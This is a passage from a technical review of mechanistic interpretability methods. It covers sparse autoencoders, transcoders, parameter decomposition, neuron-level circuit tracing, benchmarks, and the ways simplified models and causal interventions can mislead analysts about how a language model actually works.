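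Unstable latents may matter less than their number suggests. Another study in the review found that the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while most unstable ones responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, the unstable latents occupied similar subspaces from run to run, much as a repeated eigenvalue determines a subspace but not the individual eigenvectors in it. An analyst can then make claims only about the subspace as a whole.

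The two runs need independent starting weights. One type of dictionary appeared very stable only because every run started from the same point.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A more basic control compares a trained dictionary with one that had little chance to learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on activations from Gemma-2-2B with one part restricted. In one baseline, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder at its starting values. In a third, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

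| Test | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from a written description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores are therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's features. But they don't show that dictionaries learn nothing, since part of every baseline was still trained. The third baseline is also less restrictive than it may seem, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature that was originally perpendicular to it. Other tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from baselines. When researchers tried to control GPT-2's answers in the gift-recipient task by changing a few latents, a dictionary with a frozen random decoder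 did much worse than a trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial data with known features. A dictionary could reconstruct the data well and still miss almost all the features, particularly the rare ones. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each dictionary 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

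In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to judge where the latent was active. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, but the gap was wider in small models.

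The descriptions for random models may well be correct. A random network still preserves information about which token it received, so a latent can respond to a single token, and such a latent is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers.

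Scores based on known properties separate trained from random networks much better. Shi and colleagues report that, for a transformer trained on chess moves, the best dictionaries reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries from a random transformer. Linear probes scored 0.98, so even the best dictionaries missed information that was present.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

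A dictionary's reconstruction error is the part of the activation that its latents don't explain. One way to measure its importance is to put the reconstruction back into the model and find the point in training at which the original model performed equally badly. For a dictionary with 16 million latents at a single layer of GPT-4, that point was about 10% of the way through the training compute. The 65% of variance explained in Claude 3 Sonnet may therefore overstate how much behavior a dictionary preserves.

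Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. A curve fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B levels off with 18.6% of the variance unexplained, although that limit is extrapolated beyond the dictionary sizes anyone tested.

The error term also shares a weakness of principal components, because squared error gives more weight to directions with more variance. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary dictionary devoted 593 latents to the neighborhood of a single high-variance direction, even though scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. A dictionary trained to preserve both the output and later activations used two latents there.

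### Transcoders and interference weights

A dictionary describes what a layer represents but not how an MLP computes it. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. An analyst can then calculate how much an active latent i in one layer contributes directly to latent j in a later one:

zᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

The dot product, called a virtual weight, is the same on every input. If virtual weights were reliable, an analyst could read a network's connections from them without running the network on any text.

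Superposition makes virtual weights harder to interpret, because latents with overlapping directions have nonzero virtual weights between them even if they are unrelated. The triangle's network only copies its features, so each feature should connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the others with 0, but the weights between different features are −0.5. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

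In the triangle, ignoring small weights would remove the interference. Olah and colleagues also trained toy networks to compute a more complicated function of 128 features in 16 dimensions. In those networks, the useful weights and the interference overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. They describe these results as preliminary.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. Rewriting it as connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs produced about 331 million virtual weights. They measured each weight in two ways:

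- **Effectiveness** estimates how much removing the weight would change the output probabilities.
- **Helpfulness** is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative value.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favored "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the prediction, it made the prediction worse. This example doesn't depend on the quality of a dictionary, because the weight connects two tokens. But the largest weights from a latent for Chinese text, which went to pieces of Chinese characters, were helpful.

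Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss (the model's average prediction error) by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that ranking these weights better is unlikely to yield a much simpler model, and that progress depends on finding better units.

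### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition looks for those units in the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and tries to use only a few of them on any input. An early version required too much computation and careful tuning, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced with a more scalable method. The newest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), is called VPD and works as follows:

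1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, W ≈ Σ uᵥᵀ-style products: each one multiplies a column vector u by a row vector vᵀ, so it reads one direction and writes another.
2. Train a second network to give each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for every token.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between g and 1. Choose some of these numbers at random and others to do as much damage as possible.
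4. Train the subcomponents and the importance scores so that the output stays the same while as few subcomponents as possible count as important.

As in a singular value decomposition, each piece has one input direction and one output direction, and it need not correspond to a single neuron. But there can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, the directions need not be perpendicular, and training selects them by their effect on the output.

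The third step is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing but removing only one does, so VPD has to count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. Many of those in the attention layers spanned several heads. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Keeping every subcomponent gave a loss of 2.72, and keeping only those with an importance above zero gave 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

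VPD seems less prone to splitting than transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew with dictionary size. It is unclear why the VPD counts are lower than in the main run. VPD also gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training objective.

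The decomposition does not fully meet its own standard. In a search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that these pieces can still destroy the model's predictions.

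Some subcomponents also appeared to perform two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activations pointed strongly along v or against it. This can happen in the one-dimensional example if two features point in opposite directions and the network has to double both, because a single weight of 2 doubles each of them. Olah and colleagues use this case to question parameter decomposition's assumption that a network's mechanisms always add up to its weights.

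Mechanisms that are always active together are hard to separate, just as features A and B were when they always occurred together. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expected VPD to have trouble separating circuits that the model uses on every token. Units can also still interfere with each other. Turner and colleagues point out that subcomponents in different layers still communicate through the residual stream, so interference can make the virtual weights between them misleading.

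## Tracing a computation through individual neurons

Dictionaries and parameter decompositions must be trained separately, and both leave part of the network's behavior unexplained. Neurons avoid these problems because they are already part of the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the neurons behind single, narrow computations in a language model and found that about 200 were enough to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

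### Finding and testing a circuit

A circuit is a small subset of a network's components and their connections that carries out one task. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In others, a phrase separates the subject from its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or the verb belongs to a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers". Each sentence has a counterfactual partner in which the noun that controls the verb is switched between singular and plural. For each kind of sentence, the researchers used 300 pairs to find the circuit and another 40 to test it.

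The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose what counts as a node, such as an MLP neuron. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes.
2. Take the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one as the output to explain.
3. Estimate how much each node contributes to this difference, and average the estimates over the training pairs.
4. Keep the k nodes with the highest scores as the circuit.
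5. On the test sentences, fix all other nodes of the same kind at their mean values and measure the logit difference again.

Let m(M) be the average logit difference of the intact model, and m(∅) the difference when all the nodes are fixed at their means. With only the nodes outside the circuit fixed, the difference is m(C). With only the circuit's own nodes fixed, it is m(M∖C). Two scores follow:

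faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the intact model's logit difference is 5 and fixing every node lowers it to 1. A circuit that gives 4.6 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.9. If fixing only that circuit's nodes lowers the difference to 1.4, its completeness is 0.1. Completeness detects redundancy, which faithfulness can miss. If other neurons can perform the same computation, the circuit may be perfectly faithful even though the model still works without it.

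### Estimating each neuron's contribution

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, too many to ablate one at a time. Gradients can be used to estimate each neuron's effect instead, but an estimate from a single gradient can be badly wrong. Suppose the output is ReLU(v − 1), where v is a neuron's activation, and v is 0 on the counterfactual sentence and 2 on the original. The output is then 1 higher on the original. Multiplying the change in v by the gradient gives an estimate of 0 if the gradient is taken on the counterfactual sentence and 2 if it is taken on the original.

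Integrated gradients averages the gradient over small steps between the two activations. With ten steps, the average in this example is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. This takes ten backward passes through the network instead of one, and the estimates can still be noisy in deep models.

The alternative is RelP (relevance patching), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) describe in *RelP* and Arora and colleagues developed at the same time. It replaces the network with a simpler one that gives the same output on one particular sentence. An analyst runs the model on that sentence and records the quantities that make it nonlinear: the scale that each normalization divides by, the attention weights, and the factor by which each MLP's nonlinear function multiplies its input. Holding these constant makes most of the network linear, and a single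 backward pass then gives a gradient for every neuron. As before, a neuron's score is its gradient times the change in its activation.

Gated MLPs need one more correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If the two are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each by its gradient gives 12 twice, for a total of 24. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, so the contributions add up to 12.

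Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on the gift-recipient task in eight language models. They compared its estimates with the true effect of replacing activations with those from a counterfactual prompt. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the plain gradient. But they summed the scores over all the axes of each output, so this result doesn't show how accurate RelP is for single neurons. RelP also freezes the attention weights, so a neuron's score omits its effect on where a head attends.

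The replacement network is only a tool for ranking neurons. Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model.

### Small circuits, if the activations are the right ones

With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents. RelP eliminated this difference in size, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

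Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because their "neuron" baseline was MLP outputs, whose axes the architecture does not single out. A single neuron writes to the residual stream along a direction that generally involves all 4,096 axes, so one unit before the output matrix looks like thousands after it. If the direction is random, preserving 90% of its squared length takes about 1,800 axes, even when an analyst picks the axes with the largest components.

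Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference in circuit size. A direct test would be to rotate the MLP activations at random, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and trace the circuit again. If they are right, the circuit should become much larger.

The advantage over MLP outputs also appeared in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, the circuits again differed in size by a factor of about 100, and using autoencoders with 65,000 latents instead of 16,000 did not noticeably shrink the latent circuits. The result also held in Llama when Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's change from zero to find circuits, instead of using counterfactual sentences. This matters because many behaviors don't come with matched pairs of sentences.

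A circuit with few neurons can still have too many connections to read. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that reasonably thorough circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily, and suggest clustering the neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a two-step computation in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model might first identify Texas and then retrieve Austin. Earlier researchers had used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent can write to several later layers, to find such a chain in another model.

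The tracing method returned 257 neurons for this question, after Arora and colleagues excluded 12 that were active on every dataset and at many token positions. They picked 23 of the 257 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin".

These groups match those from the earlier study, but that is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers chose the neurons by their descriptions and already knew which categories to expect. The interventions are more convincing. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling the group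 for states did not change the top answer.

Rescaling the activation of one neuron from the group for saying a capital changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions about state capitals. For example, the model would answer "Texas" instead of "Austin".

Intervening on the model's own neurons is a useful check on circuits from transcoders, because a transcoder can produce the right output while misrepresenting the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations.

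### Why polysemantic neurons can form a small circuit

A small circuit for one task does not show that its neurons have only one meaning. In the earlier layer with four neurons and six features, each feature uses a different pair of neurons. If a task varies only one feature and the other five stay inactive, the circuit consists of that feature's two neurons. The other two neurons are inactive throughout, so fixing them at their means changes nothing and the faithfulness is 1. Fixing the circuit's own neurons at their means removes all variation, so the completeness is 0. Both scores are ideal, but each neuron in the circuit also helps to represent two other features that the task never activates.

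This is why the results on verbs are compatible with the Python pruning experiment, which found no clear set of neurons for a much broader skill. One check would be to trace many unrelated tasks and see how often the same neurons reappear.

The scores also leave out anything that stays the same throughout the task. If certain neurons make the model predict a verb after every test sentence, fixing them at their means barely changes their activations. Even if it did, an equal effect on the logits of "is" and "are" would leave the difference between them unchanged. The 200 neurons explain why the model predicts one verb form over the other, but not why it predicts a verb at all. The attention heads also keep running during the test, so the neurons are sufficient only in combination with them.

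A neuron's apparent meaning can depend heavily on the data, as an experiment on addition shows. Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned model 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution to the output depended on a digit of the answer. For each possible last digit, the best neuron separated answers ending in that digit from the rest with an AUROC above 0.93.

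One neuron that identified answers ending in 7 has an automatically generated description about years, such as 2017 and 1797, in texts about US presidents. Another, which tended to contribute when the tens digit was 6, has a description that mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s. Each neuron may have a single broad meaning, such as "a number ending in 7", or several meanings that happen to share a digit. Addition problems alone cannot show which, because they don't include text about presidents.

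### Axes, latents and supervised directions on one benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares different units on the same tests. One part evaluates methods for finding circuits, mostly among whole attention heads and MLPs. It plots faithfulness against circuit size and measures the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, so 0 is best. When Arora and colleagues ran RelP on this part with Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as a simpler gradient method. Random circuits scored 0.74. RelP's advantage for single neurons therefore does not carry over to larger components.

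The other part of the benchmark tests whether a set of units represents a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. Adding 17 + 25 involves a carry, while 30 + 47 does not. If the chosen units represent the carry, copying their values from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of these substitutions that produce the predicted answer.

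Mueller and colleagues tried the swap with several kinds of units. For axes, principal components and autoencoder latents, they trained a mask to select the units that worked best. For supervised directions, they trained the directions themselves to make the swaps succeed. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

| Units swapped | Position of the correct answer in a science quiz | Carried 1 in addition | Continent of a city |
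|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions | 74 | 54 | 75 |
| Selected axes | 69 | 47 | 68 |
| Selected principal components | 72 | 37 | 62 |
| Selected latents | 55 | 38 | 64 |
| The whole activation vector | 47 | 35 | 53 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder latents are no better than "neurons", but they use "neurons" to mean the axes of any hidden vector. The vectors in these three tests come from the residual stream, so the result provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

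This result also seems to contradict the rotation tests described earlier, which found that the stream's axes are only slightly better than random ones. The number of axes could explain the difference, because the rotation tests match one axis at a time, whereas the mask can select any number. A large set of axes can capture most of a direction even if no single axis means anything. The 1,800 axes from the earlier calculation would hold 90% of a random direction, but also about 44% of any unrelated one. Swapping them would therefore transfer the variable along with much unrelated information, which is consistent with the mask scoring between the whole vector and the supervised directions. Training the same mask on randomly rotated axes would show whether the model's own axes contribute anything.

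Supervised directions do best on most of the benchmark, and Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that directions off the axes are generally better units. The comparison is somewhat uneven because training can fit these directions to each variable, while the other methods have to select from a fixed list. An analyst also has to know which variable to look for.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

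Transcoders provide stronger evidence that some MLP neurons are natural units, because they can learn any directions, yet some of their latents closely match single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) counted a latent as a match if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single neuron in a sparsified version of the MLP. Across 13 openly available transcoders, matching latents made up a substantial share of the active latents in late layers, where they could account for more than half of the activations.

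These latents also recurred across training runs and accounted for most of the transcoder's faithfulness to the original model. The remaining latents varied more between runs and stayed closer to their random starting weights. This suggests that much of the apparent structure in a transcoder comes from either the MLP's own neurons or chance in training. But the model may still have features spread over several neurons that a transcoder doesn't find reliably.

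### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network so that its neurons are more likely to be meaningful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the entries in each set of activations to be nonzero.

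Each neuron has so few connections that it can read from and write to only a few axes of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many axes. Sparse weights also give the stream a privileged basis that it would otherwise lack, because rotating the stream would turn weight matrices that are almost all zeros into dense ones, which are not allowed under the training rule.

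Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that still performed well, with all other nodes fixed at their average over the whole training distribution. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall prediction loss.

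The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues used their explanation of another circuit, which counts nested brackets, to predict a failure. The circuit averages a bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model failed this way, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction on new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a good score on the task used to find the circuit.

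The neuron assumption is closer to true in these models, but still not fully true. When Gao and colleagues checked nodes from the quotation-mark circuit on the whole training distribution, only some had a single meaning. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have understandable roles of their own, unlike the weights of dense models.

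Small circuits can be misleading even in these models. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size, then used the same kind of trained mask to look for a circuit that should not exist, one that continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned network than in the original.

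These failures concern the mask rather than the sparse training. A mask trained to minimize the loss can remove nodes whose absence happens to push the output towards the right answer. Arora and colleagues instead rank neurons by their estimated contributions, which gives less opportunity for this. Drori expects circuits found by attribution to be more faithful for that reason, but has not tested this.

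The main drawback of sparse weights is the amount of computation they require. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but they struggled to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

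They don't expect sparse models to match frontier models, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with learned maps between their activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

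## Checking a simplified network before relying on it

A simplified network can reproduce a model's behavior without working the way the model does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the proxy fidelity problem. In its example, researchers find no "deception circuits" in a simplified model. They could not conclude from this that the original is safe, because the simplification may have dropped the relevant parts.

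An analyst can run six checks, roughly in order of cost:

1. Name the claim and a result that would contradict it. This stops evidence for a weak claim from passing as evidence for a strong one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists common gaps of this kind. For example, a circuit that reproduces a behavior is rarely the only one that would.
2. Repeat the analysis on rotated axes. This rules out the possibility that any set of axes would have given the same result. Principal components turn with the data, so for them the analyst should instead rotate the components among themselves.
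3. Compare the chosen components with the same number of random ones. This rules out group size as the explanation. Random pruning eventually matched attribution in the Python experiment, and dictionaries with random parts scored almost as well as trained ones.
4. Vary the cutoff and the random seed. This rules out results that depend on one setting. For a claim about a single network, varying the seed of the clustering or dictionary is enough, but a claim about networks in general also needs models trained from other seeds.
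5. Intervene on the components. This rules out components that only correlate with the behavior.
6. Test on data unlike the data used for the simplification. This rules out a match that holds only on familiar inputs.

The second, third and fourth checks can often reuse recorded activations. The last two require running the model again, and their results are easier to misread.

### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

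To test whether a direction represents a property, researchers often copy the property from one input to another. If a and b are the activation vectors for the two inputs, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

b + (v·a − v·b)v

This sets b's coordinate along v to a's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If the output changes as expected, a natural conclusion is that the model uses v to represent the property.

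Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this conclusion can fail. Their simplest example is a linear network with three hidden units that copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal normally passes through h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1 along (0.707, 0.707, 0), the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5, matching the output for input 5 even though h₃ doesn't change. The patch takes the information from h₁ and sends it through h₂, a pathway the network never normally uses.

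Free choice of direction creates this risk because a patch along v can succeed as long as the inputs differ along v and moving along v affects the output. A search over all directions can add a direction that has only the first property to one that has only the second, producing a v that has both. When the patch is limited to a single neuron, that neuron must have both properties itself.

Such a search has many dimensions available in an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons feed a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues searched one MLP's activations for a direction representing which name comes first in the gift-recipient task, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little. They did the same in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced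 the model's preference for the correct name. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed on average.

| What they patched | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is what later components can't read. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues considered only the three attention heads that mainly use the order of the names. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole vector slightly strengthened the correct answer. They found a direction with an even larger effect in an MLP with random weights, which suggests that the result depends more on the layer's position than on what it has learned.

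Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The MLP patch changed the model's answer as intended only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the partial shift meaningful because several components usually share a task. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, for fitting and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts. This is a serious flaw in the factual-recall result, but the name experiment used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

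Their main objection is that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction look bad. In the toy network, they calculate that h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect, because the remaining part is left shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect, but does the same for the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network.

We can't tell from the toy network which direction is genuine, because its hidden layer is linear and has no privileged basis. Makelov and colleagues give a rotation after which the misleading direction plays the role of h₃. In a transformer, an equivalent change of axes would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. Calling the MLP direction an illusion therefore assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful. Wu and colleagues prefer to call such directions facts about the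 geometry of representations.

Successful interventions can be misleading, but the results in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) don't suggest that most are. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models so that none of their normal test prompts activated the pathways. On a pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of successful interventions with optimized directions depended mainly on the pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on subject-verb agreement did, but only when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information.

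Measuring how far a patched vector lies from natural ones did not work as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, interventions that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. Liu and Chen had more success by restricting later neurons to the ranges seen in ordinary runs and checking how much of the effect disappeared. This check was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

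Interventions on neurons can also create unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves that swapping single coordinates between natural vectors will eventually produce an unnatural one unless the natural vectors fill a box aligned with the axes. In the triangle, taking the horizontal coordinate from an input with B and the vertical one from an input with A gives (0.866, 1), which no single feature produces at any strength. An unnatural activation is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also cause changes that appear only in other contexts, so an analyst should repeat the intervention in several contexts.

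Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which all the information at a token position has to pass through. They also recommend checking more than the final output. For example, they checked which attention heads wrote to their residual-stream direction.

### Simplifications that fail on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar data also matches it on new data. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict the type of closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening brackets. The models' accuracy was perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost perfect on new patterns,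 and about 75% on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention head in the second layer, which finds the matching bracket, in three ways:

- They projected its 32-dimensional keys and queries onto their leading singular vectors, computed from 1,000 training sequences.
- They replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small number of cluster centers.
- They made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token.

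The simplified model using only four singular vectors made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. Its predictions diverged considerably on new patterns, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Clustering produced a similar gap. The clustered heads still distinguished odd from even nesting depths, but often attended to a bracket at the wrong depth. When the heads were simplified to attend to a single token, the model matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting, so it would have made the original look better than it was.

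The clustering here grouped activation vectors, not neurons, so the experiment is direct evidence about truncation and only indirect evidence about clusters of neurons.

They also trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models consistently agreed with the originals more on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Reducing one head to 16 singular vectors lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head appeared to copy text from earlier in the function. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the correct bracket.

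Fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of these gaps. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a variance cutoff could still discard a low-variance feature that matters for new inputs. Their models were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger gaps.

In a later paper, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied a related question with a different experiment. They trained 270 small transformers to recognize balanced brackets, using training data in which counting the brackets gave the same answer as checking their nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data, but they followed different rules on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. The choice of rule depended partly on the random seed and the number of layers. The effect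 of ablating an attention head on familiar data was only weakly correlated with its effect on the new strings, so the sixth check is still needed after a network passes the fifth.

Some simplifications carry over to new kinds of data. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, but some latents also responded to images of the same concepts. They call this result very preliminary. New data is most useful when it can separate competing explanations. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, recommends changes that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could be mistaken for it.

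### Separation of scales

Tests on new data cover only a sample of the inputs a model might receive. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) seek guarantees that hold even in the worst case. They treat clustering, pruning and spectral truncation as forms of coarse-graining and borrow ideas from renormalization, the framework physicists use to relate descriptions of a system at different scales.

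Their central requirement is separation of scales, which means that the discarded detail should not alter the coarse description. For a measured behavior X and a tolerance ε, one way to write it is

|X(h + δ) − X(h)| ≤ ε for every allowed change δ in the discarded part

In the triangle, discarding the horizontal axis fails this test if X is the full output, because changing that coordinate from 0.866 to −0.866 turns B into C. It passes with ε = 0 if X is only the strength of A, because A's readout depends only on the vertical coordinate. Which details are irrelevant therefore depends on the claim, which is another reason to state the claim first.

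Greenspan and colleagues also ask that the analyst's cutoff fit the model's resolution, meaning the finest distinctions it has learned. A dictionary that splits one learned feature into ten is too fine, but a coarser description is acceptable if it still predicts X. A sharp drop in a kernel's eigenvalues may indicate where the model's resolution ends, though they acknowledge that finding the right scale largely takes experiment. They also warn about components that look negligible at the chosen scale but decisively affect behavior.

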